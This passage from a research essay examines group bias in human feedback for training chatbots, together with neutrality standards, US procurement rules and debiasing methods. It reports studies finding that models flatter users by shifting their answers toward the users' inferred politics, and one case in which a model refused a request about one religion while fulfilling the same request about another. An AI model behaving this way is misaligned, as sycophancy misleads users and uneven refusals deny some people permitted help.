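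Annotators may have had more to do with the better treatment of humans. In Wang's experiment, the agents stopped favouring their own group when the others were human. In Soffer's, wrong answers from a human group did not put models off the way wrong answers from other out-groups did. Wang and colleagues attribute their result to a norm the models have learned, and Soffer's team suggests that training may have rewarded deference to people. Soffer's team also offers a simpler explanation for its own result, that the models may have assumed unlabelled participants were human, in which case labelling them as human would change nothing.

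If preference training is the cause, this would be an unusual annotator effect. Annotators differ in party, religion and race, but they are all human, and presumably most would mark down an answer that treated humans as the enemy. Comparing Democrats' feedback with Republicans' would not reveal the effect, because both groups would mark such answers down. Researchers could look for it by giving base models the same allocation task as a text to complete and checking whether they also spare humans.

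In an earlier experiment, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) assigned GPT-4o a political party instead of a colour. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, they asked it to rate its agreement with six Republican and six Democratic statements from −3 to +3, then told it that it was a Republican or a Democrat and asked again.

| GPT-4o's assigned identity | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
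| None | −1.53 | +2.43 |
| Republican | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | +2.84 |

When given a Republican identity, GPT-4o moved 2.43 points towards Republican statements and 2.97 points away from Democratic ones. Dong and colleagues conclude that rejection of the out-group was at least as strong as support for the in-group. For the Democratic identity, the scale partly explains this result. GPT-4o already agreed so strongly with Democratic statements that its agreement could rise by only 0.57 points, while its agreement with Republican statements could fall by 1.47.

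These shifts are weak evidence about annotators. A model trained on millions of arguments between Republicans and Democrats can imitate either side when instructed to, and a convincing imitation includes rejecting the other party's opinions. In the first row, GPT-4o leaned towards Democratic statements without any instruction. Annotators may have caused this, but so may the training text or OpenAI's own rules for its models, and this experiment cannot separate these causes.

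### From people to models and back

Annotators also use AI, read AI-written text, and talk to people who have done both. If a model picks up a bias from people and then strengthens it in others, the next round of feedback will be more biased than the first.

The cooking game provides evidence for both halves of such a loop. The agents learned from people's play how much to share. In a separate part of the experiment, the computer program helped a randomly chosen half of the participants. Those it helped went on to share about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. This influence was good, and participants thought the program was another player. Oliveira and colleagues didn't train a new agent on the more generous play, which would have completed the loop.

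In experiments published in 2025, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot trained an AI on people's judgements of whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad. People had a slight tendency to answer "sad", and the AI exaggerated it. New participants who saw the AI's answers became more likely to answer "sad" too. These judgements did not depend on whether the faces belonged to the participants' own group, so we can't assume that in-group bias would grow in the same way.

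Whether bias keeps growing in a feedback loop depends on how strongly the annotators and the model influence each other. Suppose that annotators start with an in-group bias of 10 points, and that using a biased model adds half of the model's bias to those 10 points. If the model copies its annotators exactly, their bias will be 15 points in the second round and 17.5 in the third, and will level off at 20. If training makes the model's bias one and a half times as large as theirs, their bias will level off at 40. If training more than doubles the bias, it will keep growing until it reaches the end of the scale. Training that favours the majority's choice can easily amplify bias this much when opinion is unevenly divided, but we don't know how much people's group bias changes after they use a biased chatbot.

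Hu and colleagues warn that such loops could reinforce social biases, though their data also allow a more hopeful reading. In the real conversations, users wrote much more negatively about "them" than chatbots did, with odds ratios of 2.58 and 1.57. If people drift towards what they read, these chatbots might make their users slightly less hostile. The conversations can't show whether this happens, because users choose what to ask for. Someone who requests a speech for a villain will get hostile sentences from the chatbot, and someone who pastes in an angry letter for translation will seem hostile themselves. A better test would randomly assign people to use a more or less biased chatbot for some weeks, then have them judge the same offers or comments from both groups. Training a new model on each set of judgements would show how much of the chatbot's bias passes through its users into the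 new model.

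## Which group differences in feedback are unfair?

Suppose one Democrat accepts $3 out of $10 from other Democrats but rejects it from Republicans, while another Democrat rejects $3 from everyone. Only the first shows favouritism, because the second, who may be hard to please, treats all proposers alike. If strict people's feedback is unfair at all, the unfairness must come from using their standard to decide for everyone else.

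### The same conduct, judged differently

The argument against the inconsistent responder has three premises.

1. The Democrat and the Republican who offered $3 did the same thing.
2. In judging what people did, only a difference that matters to the question can justify different verdicts.
3. A proposer's party doesn't matter to whether $3 out of $10 is a fair offer.

If all three premises are true, nothing justifies the different verdicts, and the Republican, who would otherwise have kept $7, has a legitimate complaint. Premise 2 is a version of the old principle that like cases should be treated alike. On its own it rules out very little, since any two people differ in some way. Most real disputes are about whether the two people did the same thing and whether their group is relevant to the verdict.

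Premise 1 fails for the joke about "queers" taking over a pub, because the same words mean something different from a gay regular than from a hostile stranger. It can also fail in party politics. "The Republicans lied to voters last year and should be ashamed" is a confession if a Republican official posts it and an attack if a Democratic official does, so an annotator who labels only the Democrat's post as a partisan attack has applied the same definition to both posts.

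A useful check is whether the annotator could state their reason without naming either group. "Criticising your own party is not a partisan attack" passes because it applies equally to Democrats and Republicans, while "Republicans deserve less benefit of the doubt" fails. The check isn't foolproof, since a rule could name no group but still apply to only one.

Party might change what a $3 offer means. A Republican who offers other Republicans $5 and Democrats $3 is slighting Democrats, whereas one who offers everybody $3 is just stingy. So a Democrat might reject $3 as a slight. But the Democrat can't tell from a single offer which kind of proposer made it, and if the proposer didn't know the responder's party, the offer can't have been a slight.

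The Democrat who suspects a slight is using party as evidence of something hidden. The coders of election manifestos did much the same when they used a party label to decide what an ambiguous statement meant. Philosophers call this statistical discrimination, and it is harder to condemn than plain favouritism because it can make judgements more accurate on average. But it misjudges unusual members of a group. If a coder reads every ambiguous statement from the Greens as favourable to immigration and is right 80% of the time, the coder still misreads all the Greens who meant the opposite. That may be tolerable in a table of party positions, but it is much worse if a website removes people's posts on the same basis.

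Few of us think it wrong to give a friend better terms than a stranger, and some people would reject the argument altogether on the ground that favouring your own side is often permissible. This defence has some force for a player in an ultimatum game, who is spending their own money and may not be judging anyone. It has much less force for a paid annotator who has to say whether an offer is fair. It doesn't cover the developer, because training can turn a permissible preference into an unfair rule. A shopkeeper who gives friends a discount does nothing wrong. But if the shop's software learns to give that discount to every stranger who votes as the shopkeeper does, the strangers who pay full price have a complaint.

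### Different standards for everyone

When groups differ only in how strict they are, the case for calling the difference unfair is less direct. Whether a post stays up may depend on who happened to label it. A strict standard also burdens some people more than others. If 30% of posts in one community contain swearing and 10% in another, annotators who object to all swearing will flag posts from the first community three times as often, even if they have no bias against its members. But a lenient standard burdens people who mind the swearing. To choose between the standards, we need to know what the annotators' job is.

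Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators may play. They may extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence the designers don't have, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Imagine that 100 annotators judge whether it is offensive for a chatbot to reproduce a popular song's lyrics, including the swearwords. Sixty say no and 40 say yes, and most of the 40 are conservatives. How to interpret the 40 objections depends on which role the annotators have.

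| Annotators' role | What the 40 objections are | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Errors, if the designers see nothing offensive | Overrule them |
| Provide evidence of a fact | Testimony against the majority's answer | Usually go with the majority |
| Provide evidence of public opinion | An estimate that 40% of people object | Keep the percentage |
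| Exercise authority | Votes for the losing side | Apply a fair voting rule |

OpenAI's researchers took the first approach when they built InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down prospective annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne notes that calls for a more representative team would miss the point of such a project. A critic would instead have to argue that the designers shouldn't be the ones deciding.

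How to interpret disagreement among annotators depends on whether they are judging a fact or an opinion. Suppose they are checking whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine. If each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong, and they make their mistakes independently, a large majority is almost certainly right. Shared group loyalties would undermine this reasoning, because if 60 of 100 annotators belong to one party, they can all make the same mistake. The other 40 may also know something the 60 don't. Coyne cites the view that people outside a group often fail to anticipate how a decision will harm its members, which is a reason to want varied annotators even when there is a right answer. If the question is what the public finds offensive, the developer needs annotators who resemble the public, and shouldn't treat their disagreement as poor work.

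Authority is the most demanding role. When annotators have it, the developer has a reason to follow their decisions because of who they are, whether or not they know best. A lone annotator doesn't have this authority, but Coyne suggests that a random or representative group might, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if the developer also agrees to respect its decisions. By that standard, a team of contractors hired for their price and speed has no authority over the rest of us, however carefully they work.

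Even a representative team may not be entitled to settle everything by majority vote. Coyne says that outvoted people have more reason to accept a result when they can expect to win on other questions, and that some philosophers doubt majority rule even then. The 40 who objected to the lyrics have less reason to accept the result if the same conservatives lose every vote. Coyne uses "majoritarian collapse" to mean failing to consider a minority's preferences when ethics requires it. One cause is that developers who want to know what the public thinks use methods suited to extension, such as dropping annotators with unusual answers.

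A company can also misdescribe the annotators' role. If it selects annotators for agreeing with its staff and overrules them when they disagree, then tells the public that representative annotators made the decision, it shifts blame onto people who had no real power.

Coyne recommends choosing annotators' role according to the question: designers for a chatbot's tone, evidence for medical facts and for what people find offensive, and authority for political controversies. One example of a controversy is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. This is a hard case for the recommendation because a representative body could reasonably decide whether chatbots should discuss elections, but its vote has no bearing on who won, and a vote for refusing to answer would keep a fact from everyone who asked. Coyne does allow that annotators'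 discretion can be limited.

That limit also matters for in-group bias. Suppose Democrats accept $3 from Democrats more often than from Republicans. Their feedback is accurate evidence of how Democrats behave, so a political scientist who wants to predict their behaviour should not correct it. If the feedback is used to judge whether $3 is fair, however, it is wrong about offers from at least one party. If it is treated as a vote, it resembles a law that fines only one party's supporters for littering, which many constitutions forbid a majority to pass. The argument about like cases therefore still applies when annotators have authority. The only exception is when the developer wants to describe people's prejudices instead of acting on them.

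### Who bears the harm?

The evidence of unfairness is strongest for speakers of African American English. Studies have documented the harm both in annotators' labels and in Google's Perspective, a tool in actual use, but not how many harmless posts websites hid as a result. Any role for annotators' loyalty to their own group is an inference, since many may not have known how the words were used. Results for reward models are mixed, so we can't assume that chatbots consistently penalise the dialect.

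The evidence that pooling annotators' feedback neglects outvoted minorities is mostly mathematical. We can only infer how much this affects any commercial chatbot, and outsiders can hardly check the inference because companies disclose so little about their annotators.

The claim that some users get worse help because of their politics is also an inference. For it to be true, annotators would have to favour their own side, the reward model would have to learn this, and the chatbot would have to detect which side a user is on. There is some evidence for each step, but no published experiment appears to have tested the whole sequence, including its effect on the quality of the help. The users who get worse help would not necessarily belong to the group that annotators dislike, as the example of the AI that proposes splits showed.

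Voters could suffer a different harm if a slanted chatbot changes their minds. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which talking about politics with any of several language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The researchers had told the models to include their own subjective thoughts, but not to persuade anyone. Nothing in the experiment links the shift to annotators. Stray also points out that the shift may not be a harm if people changed their minds because they heard better arguments.

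Annotators can lose work for disagreeing. OpenAI's 75% agreement threshold is documented, but it is only plausible, not established, that such rules remove more people from one political or ethnic group. If they do, those annotators lose income and their group loses influence over the feedback. Coyne adds that excluding a group from judgements about facts can wrong its members as sources of knowledge, whatever the effect on the model.

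### What would a neutral chatbot do?

To call a chatbot slanted, we need some idea of what an unslanted one would do. Leaving people's political opinions unchanged is a poor standard, because a chatbot trained to do that, with changes in voting intention as the feedback, would learn to discourage people from changing their minds. Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, warns that it might hide good arguments or even lie. Accuracy isn't enough either, because a chatbot can mislead people using only true statements.

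Stray proposes a standard called "maximum equal approval" for chatbot answers on controversial topics. The same percentage of people on each side should approve of the answer, and that percentage should be as high as possible. People approve if they would say the answer fairly includes their perspective. They don't have to agree with it, and it can include other views too. A developer can measure approval with a survey. The invented figures below show how three answers about gun control might score.

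| Answer | Democrats who approve | Republicans who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 65% |

If 80% of the annotators were Democrats and the developer looked only at total approval, A would win with 80%. Maximum equal approval rules out A whatever the mix of annotators, provided the developer records each annotator's party. Taken literally, it selects B, but C has higher approval in both parties, so insisting on equality would leave both less satisfied. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. That version seems better, and it would favour C, since at least 65% of each party approves of it.

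Either version gives more influence to the side that is harder to please. If Republicans withheld approval from any answer that presented the Democratic case well, developers would have to move the answers towards Republicans to regain it. In-group bias could therefore distort this measure too, though asking people whether an answer includes their view fairly leaves less room for loyalty than asking which answer they like. Someone also has to decide which sides to survey. Approval is a poor guide where one side is wrong about a fact, which may be why Stray offers the method as a default for when we have no more specific knowledge.

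Other researchers deny that full neutrality is possible. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by Jillian Fisher, Ruth Appel and others, argues that what looks neutral to one person looks biased to another, and that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because even a moderate opinion is a political position. Developers also have to make many choices about data and the model's behaviour, any of which can introduce a slant.

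The same researchers reply that neutrality can be a matter of degree, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Their framework has eight techniques for approximating neutrality, which apply to a single answer, a whole AI system, or the range of systems people can choose from. The reply is convincing but incomplete. Answer C isn't neutral in any absolute sense, but it is more even-handed than A, and people from both parties could agree on that, as they often did about slant in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study. But measuring degrees of neutrality requires a scale, and people can disagree about which one to use. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss gun control is perfectly even-handed if we count the arguments it gives each side, but does badly if we count the people who feel fairly represented.

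### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), which in the order covers concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a company can partly comply by disclosing its system prompt or other documents. The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else.

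One of the order's examples is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Like the argument about the $3 offers, the complaint is that the same request got a different result because of the group.

The detailed rules came later, when Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to obtain at least a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way for them to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as "prompt pairs" on political topics. A tester might request a speech praising a Democratic senator and another praising a Republican, then compare them. This test is valid only if both requests deserve the same treatment, which is reasonable to assume for speeches. It would be a mistake to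 expect matching answers about how many governors from each party had gone to prison, because the true numbers may differ.

None of the documents on Vought's list has to reveal who the annotators were. The order's ban on *intentionally* encoding partisan judgements may not cover the annotators' influence, since a developer can hire a politically lopsided team without meaning to. A broader contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires that a system not systematically favour any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, whatever the cause. The department can withhold payment if the contractor doesn't fix the problem.

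The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, has moved the other way. Its June draft no longer named DEI but obliged contractors to "ensure" compliance with the principles (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The version that took effect on 19 October dropped most of this. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, though the government may still test it for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates for applying the order and reminded its buyers that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

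Supporters of the order can point to evidence of a slant. A Washington Post analysis, reported by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only the right's view. Scholars had earlier told Michigan Public (2025), however, that there was no proof that any major chatbot's makers had designed it to be liberal.

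Critics on the left and in civil liberties groups object that the order is itself partisan. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones, according to Jewish World Review. Jain and Brookings both said the order might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The GSA's revisions have eased some of these worries. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Jain's colleague Quinn Anex-Ries called the final clause a better balance but thought an official could still use it to coerce a company. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation was unsure what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

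The free-market R Street Institute doubts that the order conflicts with the First Amendment, but objects that terms such as "bias" have no formal definition, which leaves this and future administrations free to interpret them as they like. A Democratic president could presumably use the same words to exclude models that seemed too conservative. The software trade group BSA told the GSA that language models produce probabilistic answers and can't guarantee accuracy. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, and the final clause comes close to that.

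Others think the government isn't enforcing its standard firmly enough. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomes the aim of nonpartisan AI but objects that the December guidance lets vendors evaluate their own models, sends users' complaints to the vendor and requires changes to existing contracts only where practicable. Agencies kept using Grok after civil society groups, including Hickok's, sent the government examples of Grok's conspiratorial answers and Holocaust denial. The GSA's new clause lets the government run its own tests, but contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts.

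## What reduces group bias in feedback and in the models trained on it?

Developers can counter group bias when collecting judgements, when combining them, and when training and testing the model. No remedy removes all three effects, so it helps to know which one is causing the problem.

### Hiding or swapping the label

Hiding group cues removes in-group bias, because annotators can't favour a proposer for supporting their party if they don't know which party the proposer supports. It also removes any target effect that comes from the label. It doesn't change the annotator effect, because someone who rejects every low offer will still do so.

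*High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) gives some evidence that removing certain texts from the training data reduces bias. A model trained on experts' labels to recognise emotion in text was biased about well-known Polish politicians. When the researchers trained a second version without any text that named a politician, the bias fell significantly, which suggests that a good part of it came from the annotators. However, the second version also lost whatever else it could have learned from those texts.

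Hiding the source can also remove context that annotators need, as with the joke about the pub, and it is hard to do thoroughly. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) reports that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer removed gender-sensitive language as well as party names from the Austrian manifestos before their coders saw them. Presumably some parties use such language more than others.

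The alternative is a swap test, which measures the bias by showing annotators the same offers with party labels assigned at random. If acceptance is near 50%, about 800 judgements from different people give an 80% chance of detecting an in-group bias of 10 percentage points. Finding out which annotators are biased is much harder. If one person judges 40 offers with each label, the measured gap in acceptance between labels has a margin of error of about 22 points. A developer who dismissed everyone with a measured gap of 20 points or more would miss half of those whose true gap is 20, and dismiss a few who have none.

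Random labels can also reduce bias. In the earlier example, a model learned to penalise a phrase that Republicans often used, because the annotators had seen the true party labels. With random labels, the team of Democrats would have accepted 65% of offers whether or not they contained the phrase, so a model trained without the labels would not have learned to penalise it. However, the method requires the developer to tell annotators things that aren't true, and it fails if they notice that the messages don't fit the labels.

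### Balancing the annotators

A developer who cannot hide or randomise the party can still choose the annotators. The table shows how the mix of annotators changes the results in the invented example.

| Annotators | Democrats' offers accepted | Republicans' offers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Democrats | 75% | 55% | 20 points towards Democrats |
| 60% Democrats | 65% | 65% | None |
| Half and half | 62.5% | 67.5% | 5 points towards Republicans |
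| All Republicans | 50% | 80% | 30 points towards Republicans |

Replacing a team of Democrats with a balanced one turns a 20-point gap into a 5-point gap in the other direction, because balance cancels most of the in-group bias but leaves the target effect. A team that is 60% Democrats would remove the gap, but only because the extra Democrats' favouritism would offset the target effect. The right mix would differ for another offer, and the developer would need a swap test to find it.

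Balancing annotators across groups also reduces bias only on average. If one annotator judges each offer, a Republican's $3 offer has a 55% chance of being accepted by a Democrat and an 80% chance of being accepted by a Republican. Balancing becomes expensive when several divisions matter. Two parties, two genders and three racial groups make 12 combinations, so a developer who wanted 50 annotators in each would need 600.

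### Reweighting, and choosing whose views count

If the data are already lopsided, the developer can reweight them by multiplying each judgement by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the annotators. In the earlier example, 70% of annotators chose answer A 90% of the time, the other 30% chose it 10% of the time, and A won 66% of the comparisons. If the two groups are equally large in the population, each judgement from the larger group of annotators counts 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 times, and each one from the smaller group counts 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 times. A then wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the comparisons.

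Reweighting, like balancing, corrects for whom the company hired but leaves the target effect in place. It also makes estimates less precise. With a 70/30 split, 100 reweighted annotators give about as much precision as 84 equally weighted ones. With a 95/5 split, they give about as much as 19, because five people account for half the total weight.

Reweighting also can't correct a slant the reward model had before it was trained on the annotators' choices. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently favoured the opinions of some social groups over others, and that different models ranked the groups in a similar order (an average correlation of 0.67). This may be because developers build reward models from language models trained on much the same text.

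Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the developer choose whose views count on a particular question. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would label a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for instance six women and six men, and the system predicts the verdict of annotators who fit that description. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe jury learning as a way to keep dissenting perspectives that a single majority label would erase. When Gordon's team asked practitioners to compose juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications, but that figure doesn't show whether the new classifications were better.

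Jury learning makes the choice of whose judgments count explicit, but it doesn't reduce in-group bias. For a post that uses the word "queer", a jury with gay members would have knowledge that other annotators lack, but its judgments would also reflect any loyalty those members feel to their group. Jury learning also needs many labels from each juror, because Orlikowski's team found that demographic traits are poor predictors of how a particular person will judge.

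### Protecting the worst-served group

A developer can learn a separate reward for each group instead of pooling everyone's comparisons. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* tested this. Ordinary RLHF matched the best-served group's preferences 56.2% of the time and those of two minorities 41.2% and 40.3%. Separate rewards raised the minorities to 68.8% and 73.1%, and the majority by 7.3 points. The paper treats the remaining gap of 9.6 points as misalignment that separate rewards failed to remove. But if the majority started at 56.2%, as the figures imply, it finished at 63.5%, so the gap now favored the minorities.

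Even with separate rewards, the developer has to train one chatbot for everybody. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains it at each step for whichever group has the lowest reward. Annotators don't have to state their group, because the method infers it from their choices. It starts with two reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that better predicts their choices, retrains both, and repeats. In the tests, it had put every annotator in the right group after four rounds.

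In the earlier example, answers A, B and C were worth 6, 1 and 4 to one group and 3, 9 and 4 to the other. B has the highest average, 5, but is worth only 1 to the first group. If the chatbot has to settle on one answer, the MaxMin rule picks C, because then neither group gets less than 4. Average satisfaction with C is 4, one point lower than with B.

This rule depends on what counts as zero reward for each group, which the developer can't learn from comparisons. Adding 5 to all the rewards of the group that likes A would fit its choices equally well, because those choices depend only on the differences between rewards. Its rewards would then be 11, 6 and 9, and the rule would pick B. The developer therefore has to choose a zero for each group, perhaps the reward of the original chatbot's answers.

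Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups with different tastes. As the ratio of majority to minority users rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70% to 42%. A chatbot trained on the 10:1 data beat the original model 55% of the time by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's, while one trained with MaxMin-RLHF scored 57.5% and 60%. However, the MaxMin-RLHF chatbot apparently learned from equal numbers of both groups, so the fairer comparison is with a chatbot trained using a single reward model on equal numbers, which scored 56% and 52%. With only 50 test prompts, the 8-point difference by the minority's standard could easily be chance.

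*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examines whether the protection still works when the worst-served group is also rare in the data, since a reward model trained on feedback from few people may represent them badly. It proposes that the groups' reward models share what they learn about the preferences the groups have in common, so that a small group's data is needed mainly to learn how that group differs.

### A model for each group?

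Giving each group its own chatbot would avoid the compromise. That makes sense for the length or tone of answers, where one user's choice doesn't harm anyone else. It is a worse idea when the chatbot judges other people. In the acceptance example, giving each party its own model would fully restore the in-group bias that balance had mostly cancelled, and that bias would harm the proposers, who chose neither model.

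Chatbots already adapt to their users' politics without being designed to personalise answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave models survey questions after introductions that described the person asking. The introductions ranged from a progressive Democrat, through researchers at a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank, to a conservative Republican. As the introductions moved from left to right, every model's answers shifted more or less steadily from Democrats' opinions towards Republicans'. The Democratic introduction had less effect than the Republican one because the answers were already close to Democrats' opinions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a user's stated identity affected the answers of one of Alibaba's models whether it appeared in the system prompt or in the user's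 own message. A company that stored users' politics to personalise answers would probably strengthen this tendency.

### Rewarding agreement across groups

Community Notes takes the opposite approach and looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. Its published formula predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

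The system estimates all these terms from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's party. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for that side's approval, and the note's own helpfulness stays low. Readers see the note only if its helpfulness passes a threshold.

A formula of this kind fits the acceptance example exactly. The average is 65%, and the two parties are equally lenient. An offer from a Republican adds 2.5 points and one from a Democrat subtracts 2.5. Sharing the proposer's party adds 12.5 points, and not sharing it subtracts 12.5. Democrats therefore accept 65 − 2.5 + 12.5 = 75% of offers from Democrats. Dropping the last term leaves 62.5% for Democrats' offers and 67.5% for Republicans', the same as with a balanced team, whatever the actual mix of annotators. The method would also remove any differences in leniency. The target effect remains, because the method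 can't separate a prejudice that both sides share from a fact that both sides recognise.

A similar idea works for model-written text. In 2022 Michiel Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write statements that people with different opinions could endorse. Participants preferred its statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some participants' opinions, those participants were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement.

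Chakraborty and colleagues warn that consensus-based methods may under-represent marginalised groups. One reason could be that the Community Notes formula places raters on a single axis. If that axis runs from political left to right, a small religious minority with members at both ends could object to a note with little effect on its score.

### Annotators who misreport

These methods work as intended only if annotators report their preferences honestly, and partisans may have reasons not to. In the earlier example, 48 Democrats made the pro-Democratic answer win by pretending to dislike the neutral one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that developers should choose payments, samples and rules for combining feedback that still work when some participants try to manipulate them.

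Annotators can still gain by misreporting their preferences when a method protects the worst-served group, as Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove for MaxMin-RLHF in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A group that exaggerates its unhappiness, for example, may become the one that the method protects. For a method that maximises average satisfaction, they construct a case in which one dishonest annotator eliminates nearly all of that satisfaction by overstating a preference about something nobody cares about.

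A rule for combining annotators' feedback is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof rule achieves at most a tenth of the best possible average satisfaction with ten annotators, and at most a hundredth with a hundred. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem that such a rule must either follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

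They avoid this result by making an extra assumption, roughly that the chatbot can adjust each feature of its answers independently of the others. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each feature, then takes the median. Suppose five annotators value criticism of Republicans at 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2. If one of the annotators at 2 claims 20 instead, the average jumps from 1.2 to 4.8, but the median stays at 1. The method makes lying nearly pointless if annotators supply enough comparisons. But a median ignores how strongly an honest minority feels. If 60 annotators value a feature at 1 and 40 value it at −10, the median is still 1.

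Developers could also use payment to encourage honest answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes for questions that have no verifiable correct answer. One of the simplest pays two annotators when their answers agree. This discourages careless answers, but it also rewards members of a minority for guessing what the majority thinks, which would hide the differences that jury learning and MaxMin-RLHF are designed to preserve.

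These papers don't measure how often annotators misreport. The theory assumes that people know how the developer will combine their feedback and care about the finished model. Partisans who organise to give a chatbot thousands of thumbs-downs fit those assumptions better than contractors whose employer checks their answers.

### Training a model to treat opposites alike

A developer can also train the model to be even-handed without changing the feedback. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for bias that shows only when answers are compared. When asked to attack Christianity, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique. When asked to attack Islam, it refused to write a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique of particular laws, movements and interpretations.

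Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The model receives the same request about both subjects in a pair, for example to argue that each is good or that each is wrong, for a total of 1,000 pairs of requests. An AI judge scores sentiment consistency by comparing the rhetoric of the two answers, and helpfulness consistency by rating how helpful each answer is. A model has to do well on both, because it could be balanced but useless if it hedged about everything, or helpful but slanted if it wrote propaganda for whichever side the user named.

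Political Consistency Training uses about 500 prompts to train for balanced rhetoric and about 500 others to train for helpfulness alone. For balanced rhetoric, an AI model first writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. A judge then places the trained model's answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward is highest at 3. The training multiplies this reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but evasive answer gets little reward.

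| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with a system prompt asking for even-handedness | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The small trained model beat every commercial model in the test on both scores. The system prompt, which Anthropic uses on its website, mostly improved one score while worsening the other.

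Despite its name, helpfulness consistency is an average over all the answers, so a model that always helped the left and never helped the right would score 50%, the same as one that half-helped everyone. At 95.1%, the two sides can't be more than about 10 points apart, so this hardly matters. Scores also rose from 82% to 98% on a separate test that does compare how a model handles opposing requests.

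The training carried over to a rather different question: how many people from one group the model would trade for people from another. The value it placed on people with various political views typically differed from the value it placed on moderates by a factor of about 28 before training and about 5 afterwards.

Political Consistency Training therefore reduces target effects in a model, whether or not they came from annotators. The main test can't measure in-group bias, because the requests don't reveal which side the user is on. The topics are mostly American, and each test is a single exchange. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning answers and judged the model during training, so if those answers were lopsided, the model was trained towards the wrong balance. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint between left and right is not always the consensus,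 and suggest that developers might aim for the views of a citizens' assembly instead. Like the prompt pairs that US agencies can ask for, the method also assumes that both subjects in a pair deserve the same treatment. But one pair is drug decriminalisation and the war on drugs, and the evidence for the two may not be equally good.

### Can AI judges replace the annotators?

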